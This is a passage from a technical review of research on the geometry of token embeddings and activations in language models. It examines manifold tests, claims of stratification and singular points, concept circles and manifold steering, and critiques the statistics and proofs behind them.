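The table gives the paper's results. The last two columns give the median of the estimated dimensions at smaller and at larger radii.

| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Fail fiber-bundle test, smaller / larger radii | Dimension, smaller radii | Dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
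| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 | 5 |

Of the 195 tokens that fail the manifold test, only 23 also fail a fiber-bundle test. The other 172 show no significant increase in slope, so a smooth manifold with an edge could explain their results. In Pythia-6.9B, this explanation cannot be ruled out for any token.

The tokens that failed include "chemist", "laughable" and "Disney" in GPT-2, "clojure" and "Leopold" in Llemma-7B, "ember" and "monitor" in Mistral-7B, and "1990" and "psychotic" in Pythia-6.9B. Robinson and colleagues describe patterns in these lists that only partly hold. They say the GPT-2 failures are tokens that can only begin a word, but they mark only 45 of the 68 that way. We would need to know how common such tokens are in GPT-2's whole vocabulary to tell whether that share is unusual. They call nearly all the Pythia-6.9B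 failures word fragments or meaningless strings, but about half are whole English words, such as "Hebrew" and "chairman".

According to the paper, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical token sets, but its lists of 33 tokens for one model and 40 for the other have none in common. The paper attributes this to differences in training. Chance could also explain it, because random selections of those sizes from 32,016 tokens would rarely overlap.

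### How many failures to expect by chance

If all the tokens in GPT-2 satisfied the null hypothesis, about 50 of the 50,257 would still have a p-value below 0.001. Across the four models, about 165 tokens would be expected to fail by chance, compared with the 195 that did fail. This comparison matters only if the p-values are not already corrected for the number of tokens tested. A caption in the paper describes them as accounting for multiple testing but doesn't name the procedure. Chance could explain most of the failures if the correction covers only the different slope changes tried at one token, but practically none if it covers all the tokens in a vocabulary.

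Without a correction across tokens, the published p-values for accidental failures should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. Between 0.0005 and 0.001, GPT-2 has 24 tokens and Mistral-7B has 16, close to the 25 and 16 expected by chance. But Llemma-7B has only 5, compared with 16 expected, so the match is too inconsistent to settle the matter.

The four lists contain 18 tokens with p-values below 0.00001, and chance alone would produce fewer than two. If the individual p-values are accurate, some of the failures are therefore probably real, even without a correction for multiple testing.

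A strict check is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% for GPT-2, a token needs a p-value below about 0.000001. If the published values include no correction across tokens, seven pass this stricter threshold:

- "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2
- "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic character in Llemma-7B
- "CV" in Mistral-7B
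- "psychotic" in Pythia-6.9B

There is still evidence against the first null hypothesis in all four models, since each keeps at least one rejection. The only evidence against a fiber bundle would be the token "Xan", because no other token has both a rise in slope and a p-value this small.

### Tight bends and uneven density

A real change of slope can still come from a smooth manifold. The predictions about slopes hold only at radii below the reach, and Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting the curves of a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than the value they chose, a token can fail the test because the manifold bends tightly or nearly touches itself. For example, the slope around a point on a long, thin tube is 2 until the ball encloses the tube's whole width, and then falls to 1. On a Swiss roll, the slope rises when the ball reaches the next turn.

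The researchers acknowledge this in most of the paper, where they use "irregularity" to mean either high curvature or a singular point. However, one sentence in their discussion of limitations states that rejecting regularity implies singularity, which the test cannot establish. Two lines that cross in three-dimensional space stop crossing if one moves aside slightly, and the result is a smooth manifold with a tiny reach. If the shift is much smaller than the distances between data points, no test on those points can detect it. In GPT-2, the slope changes at "¢" and "$" occur at radii between 3.8 and 4.0, only slightly beyond each token's nearest neighbours, so the table contains little information about structure at smaller scales.

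Uneven token density could also cause a token to fail the test. The theorem about slopes applies in the limit of small radii, where the density hardly varies within the ball, and the radii in the test may not be small enough. Suppose that tokens lie along a line with a density of 10 per unit length, except that on one side of the chosen token the density rises to 1,000 beyond a distance of 1. Increasing the radius from 1 to 1.1 raises the count from 20 to 121, which corresponds to a slope of 19 although the line has dimension 1. A steep but smooth rise in density would have a similar effect, so a token in a sparse region near a crowded one might fail without any singular point nearby.

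The same difficulty affects another 2024 result. Robinson and colleagues found that their curves bend upwards and inferred that the strata have strongly negative curvature, like the surface of a saddle. This inference assumes that tokens are spread roughly evenly, but the curve also bends upwards if density increases away from the token. In their check on a flat disc, where the true curvature is 0, the middle half of the estimates ranged from −65 to 117.

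### Llemma-7B's 4,096 dimensions

The small-radius dimension estimate for Llemma-7B is 4,096 at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, the same as the number of coordinates in each token embedding. At that slope, increasing the radius by 0.1% includes about 60 times as many tokens, which suggests a thin shell of points at nearly the same distance.

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues saw such a shell around both of the Llemma-7B tokens they plotted. The nearest 100 or so tokens were all equally far away, so the curve began with a vertical line. They suspected an artefact of how the embedding table was constructed, possibly rounding, and left these neighbours out. The median dimension estimate for tokens without a digit was then 10.5. A clump of about 100 nearly identical embeddings would also produce a vertical line, because they would all be about equally far from any token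 outside the clump.

A later paper, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025), instead interprets the shell as a high-dimensional sphere that surrounds almost every token and mostly represents noise and the model's uncertainty. On this view, the lower-dimensional structure at larger radii represents the meaning. Equal distances are consistent with both this interpretation and the shell being an artefact.

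The figures for Llemma-7B also show that passing the manifold test means little. At least three quarters of its tokens have a small-radius estimate of 4,096, and at least three quarters have a large-radius estimate of 14 or less, so at least half have both. The slope for these tokens drops from 4,096 to 14 or less, yet only 33 tokens failed the test. The test must either exclude this drop or treat it as statistically insignificant.

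### Varying dimension across the whole table

Robinson and colleagues also conclude that none of the embedding tables is a manifold globally, because a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and the estimated local dimension varies widely within each vocabulary. This argument is separate from individual tokens' failures on the manifold test. The quartiles of the dimension estimates on their conference poster cover only tokens that passed the test, and in GPT-2 the middle half of the small-radius estimates still runs from 20 to 531.

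Robinson and colleagues found the clearest contrast in their 2024 paper, between tokens with and without digits. In GPT-2, the 1,694 tokens with a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, compared with 498 for the others. Ordinary estimation error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers suggested that GPT-2 handles numbers poorly because its numeric tokens lie close together and the model treats them as interchangeable. That explanation is speculative, because the three models they compared also differ in size and training.

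The estimates vary much less in the other two models at the radii used in 2024. For tokens without digits, the middle half of the estimates lies between 9.4 and 11.2 in Llemma-7B and between 5.1 and 6.1 in Mistral-7B. Nearly half of the numeric tokens in these models have an estimated dimension near 0, meaning that they have almost no close neighbours, but the two vocabularies contain only 44 and 31 numeric tokens.

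A union of separate manifolds can have pieces of different dimension, so varying dimension alone does not imply singular points. To show that the pieces are attached, Robinson and colleagues plotted the embedding tables with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane, and found that the estimated dimension changes abruptly within what looks like a single connected region. They argue that t-SNE rarely merges separate regions, but it distorts distances, so the plots are weak evidence that the pieces are attached.

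The dimension estimates can also vary on a smooth manifold. A trumpet-shaped surface has dimension 2 everywhere, but the estimate is close to 1 where the tube is narrower than the gaps between data points. The varying estimates, like the failures of individual tokens, are therefore evidence against a manifold with a large reach, but not against every smooth manifold. At small enough radii the estimates stop varying, because every token in a finite vocabulary is then isolated and has dimension 0.

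### Words with several meanings

In *Topology of Word Embeddings: Singularities Reflect Polysemy* (2020), Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius proposed a link between words with several meanings and singular points. For example, "bank" has only one embedding, so if words about rivers and words about money form two smooth sheets in an embedding table, the sheets have to touch at that embedding, like two spheres glued at a point.

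To support a link between failing the test and ambiguity, Robinson and colleagues give examples from their lists of failing tokens. Both "affect" and "monitor" can be a noun or a verb. Adding a letter to the fragment "aunder" makes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money, and "wins" can be the start of "winsome". But many common English words have more than one meaning, and so do most fragments if enough letters can be added to them. The lists also contain "Malaysian", "Thankfully" and "donor", which are less obviously ambiguous. A more direct test would be to compare the number of meanings of failing tokens with that of passing tokens of similar frequency, which the paper does not do.

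Two other details weaken the link. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B share a vocabulary, so the same ambiguous words should tend to fail in both models, but no word fails in both. The paper's table also lists more fiber-bundle failures at smaller radii (13) than at larger ones (10), although its text reports that failures are more frequent at larger radii and describes this as consistent with the link.

### Whether context can remove singular points

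Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot permanently remove the singular points of an embedding table, even though the surrounding words in a sentence about fishing make the meaning of "bank" clear. Let T be the continuous space that the token embeddings sample, and let Tʷ be the space of all sequences of w tokens. By their lemma, if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y must be one too. Taking X = Tʷ⁻¹ and Y = T shows that if T is not a manifold, the spaces for two consecutive sequence lengths, Tʷ⁻¹ and Tʷ, cannot both be manifolds.

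The lemma is false as stated for arbitrary topological spaces. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed a counterexample called the dogbone space, which is not a manifold even though its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The paper's proof wrongly treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a smooth map of full rank, which assumes that Y is smooth.

The lemma holds if X and X × Y are smooth submanifolds of the coordinate spaces that contain them. A correct proof projects onto X instead of Y. The product contains a copy of X for every point of Y, so the projection has full rank. The points that project to any one point of X therefore form a smooth manifold, which is a copy of Y.

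This smooth version applies here because T lies in the model's embedding space, and it gives a stronger conclusion than the paper's. The map that keeps the first token of a sequence and replaces the others with fixed ones sends Tʷ smoothly onto a copy of T and leaves every point of that copy where it is. By a standard theorem, the image of a smooth manifold under such a map is also a smooth manifold. So if T has a singular point, Tʷ is not a smooth manifold for any w.

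Both results concern embeddings placed side by side, before any layer has mixed them. They don't establish the shape of the activations that a model computes for "bank" in different sentences.

### Whether singular points reach the output

The paper's second theorem concerns the output. Let d be the dimension of some manifold that contains all of T, let ℓ be the number of coordinates in an embedding, and suppose that someone collects m output tokens from a model with a context window of w tokens. If

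m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w

then a generic transformer carries Tʷ into the output without gluing points together or tearing the space apart, so any singular points remain. The first condition comes from comparing dimensions. The input varies in wd dimensions and the output provides mℓ numbers, which must be more than twice as many. A curve illustrates why. Drawn at random in a plane it may well cross itself, but in three dimensions, more than twice its own, a tiny nudge removes any crossing.

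For Mistral-7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the median small-radius dimension is 48, so m, the number of output tokens, must exceed 96. Pythia-6.9B needs at least 217 output tokens. GPT-2 would need 1,038, slightly more than its window of 1,024, and Llemma-7B would need 8,193, twice its window. If the large-radius dimensions are used instead, all four models meet the conditions, and Mistral-7B needs 13 tokens.

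These calculations use a median, but the theorem requires a dimension large enough for every token. Using the upper quartile for Mistral-7B, which is 220, raises the requirement to more than 440 output tokens, and a quarter of the tokens have even higher estimates. The conditions can still be met as long as d is below 2,048. Even the highest local dimension may be too low, because two crossing curves have dimension 1 but no single smooth curve contains both. In the probing paper, Robinson and colleagues allow for this in Llemma-7B by doubling the highest dimension they consider, from 14 to 28. The paper with the statistical tests uses 4,096 or 11 for the same model.

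The word "generic" leaves a bigger gap. The theorem relies on a result in the probing paper that holds for almost all smooth functions, in a technical sense of "almost all". Transformers of a given size form a very small family among all smooth functions, so a property of almost all smooth functions may fail for every transformer. Training also doesn't choose the weights at random.

A singular point that reaches the output does not necessarily make the output unstable there. The map in the theorem is continuous, so sufficiently small changes in the input still cause small changes in the output. For example, the crossing of a figure eight is a singular point, but a path can pass through it without a jump.

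Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with failing tokens produce more variable responses, but they did not measure this, and their paper leaves the experiment to future work. Their conference abstract says that, of two prompts with the same meaning, the one containing a failing token "will likely" get a less stable response. Their poster says only that such tokens "may" cause instability. Carbone (2025) gives a more definite second-hand account in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, describing models as unstable near singular points and suggesting that this may be one cause of hallucinations (plausible but false statements).

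### Recovering the table from prompts

The probing paper comes closest to an experiment on outputs. In it, Robinson and colleagues tried to reconstruct Llemma-7B's input embedding table from the model's responses alone. For each input token, they cleared the context, gave the model that token after a fixed prefix, and collected 30 response tokens. At each response position they recorded the three highest probabilities, but not which tokens had them. They used the resulting 90 numbers as new coordinates for the input token. By their theorem, more than 56 numbers should be enough to preserve the dimension and any junctions of a space that fits inside a 28-dimensional manifold, but not its distances.

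They repeated this for all 32,016 tokens, which took 13 hours on a laptop, and estimated the local dimension from the new coordinates. The estimates only roughly matched the large-radius dimensions of the original table, because sampling noise widened their spread and pulled the low ones towards the overall median of about 10. They also compared 100 random tokens with 100 tokens whose original dimension was below 5, and the latter again had lower dimensions. Two other ways of recording the probabilities gave similar results.

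The experiment shows that the arrangement of the embeddings affects the model's output, but it does not show that singular points persist in the output. Robinson and colleagues checked only whether the dimension was preserved, because proving that two spaces have the same shape is extremely difficult. In the original table, the curve for the token "}" has visible corners, which they interpret as boundaries between strata. Such corners were no longer clearly visible in the coordinates recovered from the responses.

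## Surveys of separate pieces and mixed dimensions

The tests on embedding tables check for irregularities around one token at a time. Other researchers have looked for larger structure, such as separate pieces or regions of different dimension, in images, text and the activations of trained agents. The most careful of these studies concerns images, which are a network's inputs rather than its activations.

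### Image classes as separate pieces

Brown and colleagues argue that image datasets consist of separate pieces, roughly one per class. For example, one can imagine gradually changing any handwritten 2 into any other while keeping it a 2 throughout, but changing a 2 into an 8 would probably produce intermediate shapes that are neither digit.

They tested this idea with generators, neural networks that turn random numbers into images. The random numbers come from a connected space and the network is continuous, so its possible outputs also form a connected set. A single generator therefore cannot exactly reproduce a dataset made of separate pieces. If the classes are separate, one generator per class should do better than one for the whole dataset.

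Each class's generator trains only on that class's images, so the total amount of training is the same as for a single generator, though the set of generators has more parameters. As a control, Brown and colleagues also divided the images into random groups and trained one generator per group. The table gives results for two kinds of generator, Wasserstein autoencoders (WAE) and variational autoencoders (VAE). The score is the FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

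| Dataset | WAE: single / random groups / classes | VAE: single / random groups / classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.1 / 23.7 / 13.5 | 110.7 / 155.4 / 81.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 / 61.1 / 36.8 | 100.1 / 125.6 / 87.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 / 77.6 / 83.7 | 93.2 / 115.6 / 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 146.7 / 154.7 / 133.3 | 213.8 / 232.3 / 202.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 145.0 / 146.5 / 209.9 | 198.4 / 220.9 / 203.3 |

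Splitting by class clearly helped on three of the five datasets. On SVHN, the WAE scores vary too much between runs to rank. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the results worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class.

They call disconnected data the simplest explanation for the improvement, but it could also arise because a single class is simpler to model than a mixture. The control doesn't rule this out, since each random group contains every class. Ten generators might also beat one on a long, winding but connected surface if each modeled a compact part of it. The proof doesn't rule this out either, because a single generator can place arbitrarily little probability on the bridge between two pieces.

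### Dimension per class

Brown and colleagues then applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and the pattern was similar for different values of k. To check whether estimation error explained the variation, they repeated the calculation on random subsets of 1,000 images per class (300 for CIFAR-100). Except on SVHN, estimates varied much less within a class than between classes.

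The differences in estimated dimension between classes are more reliable than the estimates. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues used a generator with 120 random inputs to make 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers, and estimated their dimension at 22. They made another 64,000 with all but one input set to zero. These pictures lie on a set of dimension 1 at most, but the estimate was 3. For the two sets combined, the estimate was 5, because the low-dimensional points dominate the average.

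Classifiers tended to be less accurate on CIFAR-100 classes with a higher estimated dimension, but the correlation was weak (about −0.24 to −0.27). Brown and colleagues also point out that classes need not match the pieces exactly. For example, the 1s and 7s in MNIST may belong to one piece.

### Merging and stretching in continuous layers

The fact behind the generator test, that a continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set, also applies to a classifier with continuous layers. If the possible inputs form one piece, their activations form one piece at every layer. However, a layer can merge separate pieces. For example, the ReLU sends every number between −3 and −2 to 0 and sends the numbers between −1 and 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, so two separate intervals become one. Gaps between image classes therefore make gaps between activations possible but do not guarantee them.

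A layer can also stretch a connected piece until it looks disconnected. Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and a layer computes tanh(100x). About 985 end up within 0.1 of −1 or 1, with only 15 in between. A random sample of 50 points has about an even chance of containing none of those 15.

Continuity is less informative about language models, because their possible activations are countable, and a countable set of two or more points is never connected. Whether the activations form one piece or several therefore depends on the chosen scale.

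### Peaks in the density of activations

Some studies of activations count clusters by density instead of looking for empty space between them. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) defines a peak as a point that has a higher density than its k nearest neighbours and is not a near neighbour of any denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. The saddle between two clusters is the densest point on their border.

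Random variation in density creates false peaks, so *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) merges a peak with its neighbour if

log(peak density) − log(saddle density) < 2Z · √((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)))

where Z sets the level of confidence. With Z = 2 and k = 30, a peak survives only if it is at least 4.3 times as dense as the saddle. With k = 100, a factor of 2.2 is enough.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports about 605 such clusters in the final layer of the image transformer iGPT and 354 in ResNet152, an image classifier. The density at a saddle between two clusters is low but not necessarily zero, so these are not counts of separate manifolds. The paper also reports that the method finds more peaks when the intrinsic dimension is low. A change in the number of clusters between layers may therefore partly reflect a change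 in dimension.

### A mixture of experts for text

In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) looked for strata in the final-layer activations of language models. They used 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles.

Their model combines seven small networks, called experts. Each expert has a dictionary of 32 directions and rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of a fixed number of them, ranging from 8 for the sparsest expert to 32 for the densest in steps of 4. A gate network assigns each expert a share, and the shares add up to 1. An activation on a low-dimensional stratum should need few directions, so the gate should give a larger share to a sparse expert.

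Li and Sarwate set the number of strata to five in advance. Each table cell gives the number of principal directions that cover 75% of a stratum's variance, followed by the average number of directions its experts used.

| Stratum | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 / 20.7 | 2 / 18.4 | 4 / 21.0 |
| 1 | 11 / 20.2 | 16 / 18.6 | 9 / 17.0 |
| 2 | 10 / 19.7 | 4 / 11.7 | 3 / 21.3 |
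| 3 | 13 / 20.5 | 16 / 19.1 | 12 / 20.4 |
| 4 | 5 / 19.5 | 13 / 17.1 | 8 / 22.9 |

They conclude that the activations lie on strata of different dimensions rather than on one smooth manifold. But the method would probably have found strata either way, because it divides any data into five parts, and the parts of a single manifold can easily have different numbers of principal directions. For example, if you cut a flat 10 by 1 rectangle into a 9 by 1 strip and a 1 by 1 square, the strip has one principal direction, because 99% of its variance is along its length, and the square has two.

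The gate's choices give little evidence that the strata differ in dimension. If the gate gave every expert an equal share, the average number of dictionary directions used would be 20, and all five RoBERTa strata are within 0.7 of that. In the DeepSeek model, the strata with 3 and 4 principal directions used slightly more dictionary directions than the stratum with 12. Li and Sarwate do not report running the method on a known single manifold as a control.

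*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* proposes estimating the number of strata and their dimensions instead of fixing the number in advance. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns which way to move a noisy point to make it more like real data. Very close to a stratum, this direction is almost perpendicular to it. Collecting the directions for many slightly noisy copies of one point shows how many dimensions are perpendicular to the stratum, and the rest belong to it. The argument applies to points away from the junctions.

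### Game-playing agents

In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. They recorded about 4,500 activations, one per frame, over 250 runs. They estimated the local dimension around each activation from the slope of its log-log growth curve between 50 and 90 neighbours. Nearly all the estimates fell between 6 and 21, in four clusters. Estimates tended to be low for frames with few spotlights and high for crowded frames.

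In the two runs that Curry and colleagues plot, the estimated dimension spikes around the time the agent collects a coin, generally just before. In one run it is highest at step 12, when a second spotlight enters the frame and the agent could either avoid it or head for the coin. They suggest that the dimension depends more on the number of options available to the agent than on the spotlights. Two runs are too few to establish this. Each spotlight's position is also another thing that varies in the image, so the input's dimension probably rises too. Comparing the estimates with those for the raw frames, or for an untrained network, would help separate the two explanations.

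The estimates also depend on scale. When Curry and colleagues fixed a range of radii instead of a range of neighbour counts, the estimates ran from 6 to 45, and some frames had too few neighbours to produce one.

They also plot eight growth curves and judge, without a statistical test, that the slopes of four increase in a way that a manifold or fiber bundle would not allow. They prove that a stratified space can produce any non-decreasing growth curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes, as long as it eventually levels off. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for strata, because very few curves could count against them.

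The 2026 follow-up by Curry and Speranzon, who also ran the tests on the room with a corridor, concerns an agent that must reach a green square during a set period. The square is filled during that period and empty otherwise. The 250 runs produced 48,500 activations with 256 coordinates each, of which only about 7,600 were distinct. A three-dimensional projection showed two clouds, one for each state of the square, that together formed a rough hourglass. HADES, the test for a flat disc, flagged points near the hourglass's neck as singular.

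The separation into two clouds reflects a jump in the input, since the square is never half filled. The neck is harder to interpret. Each input includes the ten most recent frames, so for several steps after the square changes, the input contains frames of both kinds. The neck may consist of activations from these few transitional inputs, and HADES can also flag sparse regions of a smooth surface. In a second game, with about 12,000 distinct activations, HADES ran out of memory. Curry and Speranzon call their results preliminary.

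### One concept in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the resulting codes spread a single concept over several strata.

Sun and colleagues ran short prompts about nine concepts, such as the months, through three language models. They added random noise to the activations, encoded them, and collected the codes for each concept in a matrix. The matrix's rank, the number of independent directions the codes span, rose with the noise. For the months, it rose from 146 to 360 in GPT-2 and from 118 to 237 in Gemma-2-2B. They argue that the rank would have stayed constant if the codes lay on a single smooth manifold.

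That premise is false, because points on a circle in a plane span two directions but can span 100 when noise is added in 100 coordinates, even though the circle is smooth. Also, each stratum in the proof is a set of matrices with the same rank, and all the codes for a concept together form one matrix. A change in rank moves that matrix to another stratum, but it does not show that individual codes lie on different strata.

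The counting rule also determines part of the result. It counts only singular values above their lower quartile, about three quarters of the non-negligible ones. The 60 prompts about months therefore give a rank of 45 across prompts at every noise level. Sun and colleagues tentatively attribute this constancy to the prompts' consistent meaning.

Their cluster counts are more relevant to whether the activations lie on separate pieces. Before encoding, GPT-2's activations for the months formed 22 clusters and those for the weekdays formed nine. However, the prompts were single words and short phrases such as "The month of May", and more varied sentences might fill the spaces between clusters.

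### Holes in sentence representations

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2026), in *Hidden Holes*, used persistent homology to count holes in the activations for the tokens of one sentence at a time. They combine the counts into a score called perforation:

φ = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …

where H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ the number of hollow cavities, and so on. A doughnut surface has two loops and one cavity, so its score is about 2.5.

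An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. During training, its score rose from near zero to the mid-teens with English, German and Japanese text, but not with randomly generated sentences. In a transformer with 70 million parameters, the score dropped early in training and stayed below 2. Fitz and colleagues suggest that transformer activations form something like a solid ball.

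A low score does not rule out separate pieces or junctions. The formula leaves out H₀, the number of pieces, so two distant solid balls would score zero, as would two discs that cross. Each sentence also provides only one point per token, usually a few dozen at most, which is far too few to outline the shape of a whole layer's activations.

### Paths that stay within a class

Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, report a result that seems to contradict the idea of separate pieces. They took 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each pair from one class, and looked for paths between the two images along which a ResNet50 classifier would assign every point to that class. They first tried a straight line. If it failed, they moved its intermediate points to reduce the classifier's error, while a spring-like force kept the points roughly evenly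 spaced.

Gu and Borovykh found a path for each of the 25 pairs. Straight lines connected 19 pairs in the input space, 14 in an intermediate layer and all 25 in the last layer, and curved paths connected the rest. Even if 11% of all pairs had no such path, 25 random pairs would all have one about one time in twenty. Gu and Borovykh say that strong conclusions would need more experiments.

The last-layer result was certain in advance because the classifier's final step is linear. Each class's region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

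More importantly, these paths stay in the region that the network assigns to a class, which is much larger than the set of real examples. A path can therefore join two examples within that region even if they belong to separate pieces of the set. The intermediate layer has 802,816 coordinates, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072, so almost no point in the layer's space is the activation of any image.

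In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) show that such paths reveal little about data. They connected a photograph of a golf ball by a path to a picture of a revolver that they had altered until the network classified it as a golf ball. Every point on the path had a low error for "golf ball". They also found a low-error path between two synthetic inputs in an untrained network with random weights.

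Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that this is a general property of spaces with very many dimensions. In their proof sketch, they divide the input space into small cubes and label each by the network's output there. If the labels were independent, cubes with the same label would almost always connect in high dimensions. They acknowledge that independence is unrealistic, because nearby inputs give similar outputs, but expect that similarity to make connections even more likely.

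### Real gaps and thin sampling

A region may look empty because no input can land there or because the sample missed it. Suppose two clusters are joined by a bridge that contains one input in a thousand. A random sample of 500 texts misses the bridge about 61% of the time. It takes about 3,000 texts, as many as Li and Sarwate used in total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one point from the bridge. The same doubt applies to the empty regions that researchers find when they steer activations between known points.

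Denser sampling can distinguish a real gap from an accidental one, because only an accidental gap shrinks as samples are added. But accidental gaps shrink very slowly in high dimensions, so it is usually more practical to collect inputs that are likely to fall in the gap, such as handwriting that could be either a 1 or a 7.

Interpolated inputs are another option, but only if they could occur in real data. Any continuous change of the input produces a connected path of activations, so such a path is not evidence in itself. Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, which provides no information about the space between real photographs, whereas photographs of an object taken as it turns are real at every step. Text cannot be changed continuously, but one can edit a passage one word at a time, keep every version plausible, and check whether the activation moves gradually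 or jumps.

Varying k helps to rule out gaps that arise by chance. A small hole in an otherwise well-sampled region closes with a modest increase in k, while a wide gap stays open until k is about the size of the smaller piece. A sparsely sampled bridge can behave like a wide gap, so this check also needs more data. If more data are not available, discarding half the points at random gives some indication, since an empty region that then becomes much wider probably depends on the sampling.

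Dimension estimates can be checked in the same way. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) compares estimates from balls of several radii with estimates from k nearest neighbours. On a simulated sphere and line, the two methods agreed at most points. On a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, the ball method gave a dimension of 1 for the cables, 2 for the bridge's surface and 3 where the main cables meet the columns. The scan is dense and has only three coordinates, so small neighbourhoods contain many points. In a sample of a few thousand activations with a local dimension of 20, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, so agreement between the two methods may only mean that both measure at the same coarse scale.

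## Interventions along curves and surfaces that represent single concepts

When researchers survey a whole layer's activations, they have difficulty distinguishing real structure from the effects of thin sampling. Studying a single concept reduces this problem, because researchers choose the concept's values, such as the seven days of the week, and can write many prompts for each. It also makes interventions possible. If the activations for a concept trace a curve and the model uses that curve, moving an activation along it should change the output predictably. Such experiments provide the strongest evidence for smooth manifolds in activations.

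### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They started with the dictionaries of directions learned by sparse autoencoders. A dictionary tends to learn many similar directions for a circle, because it has to rebuild every point on the circle from only a few directions at a time. So they grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In layer 7 of GPT-2, they found the days of the week in order around a circle, and similar circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

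The days and months are very unlikely to fall in calendar order around a circle by chance. Ignoring rotations and reflections, seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve in about 20 million. But the correct order does not show that a model uses the circle. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do, using questions that require adding days or months. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes how they removed the model's representation of the day and replaced it with a point on the circle. Engels and colleagues concluded that the models compute with the circle as a unit.

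Researchers have since reported many other concept manifolds. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives examples such as surfaces in image models that arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness. It also describes a smooth curve that represents the number of characters in a line of text, from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues' 2025 study of a counting task.

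### Two theories of where the shapes come from

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) relate the shape of a concept manifold to distances between the concept's values. They propose that the cosine similarity of activations may encode the shortest paths along the manifold. They check the theory's main assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and token activations.

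A short calculation shows how similarity can determine path length. For two activations a and b of length 1,

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 · (cosine similarity of a and b)

Suppose that two values of a concept that are a small distance t apart have a similarity of about 1 − ct²/2, where c is a constant. Their activations are then √c · t apart. A path of many such steps has a length of √c times the distance between the values at its ends, even if the curve bends so much that the straight-line distance is far shorter. The calculation works for concepts with values that are close together, such as years and temperatures, but not for weekdays.

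Karkada and colleagues (2026) start from word statistics in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, and a language model learns such regularities in training. Suppose the similarity between two months' contexts depends only on how many months apart they are. In a 12 by 12 table of these similarities, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal directions of such a table are always waves. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves account for most of the variation, and they place month k at

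(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

These twelve points lie on a circle. For a concept that does not wrap around, such as age, the two slowest waves trace roughly an arch.

A model that compresses word statistics could form a circle even if it doesn't use the circle to compute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work that found circular representations in models that did not use them for the computation. The statistics also determine only where the twelve months lie, not whether the points between them have a meaning.

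### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues developed a general way to test whether such curves affect behaviour. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The procedure for weekdays has five steps:

1. Run all 49 combinations of a starting day and a number of days from one to seven, and record the activation of the last token at layer 28 of 32.
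2. Keep the 64 directions in which these activations vary most, and average the activations of all prompts with the same answer. This gives seven averages, one per day.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, that passes exactly through the seven averages in order.
4. Choose a start and an end, such as Tuesday and Friday, and mark 50 points along the curve between them.
5. At each point, replace the prompt's activation in those 64 directions, leave the rest of it unchanged, and let the model finish its computation.

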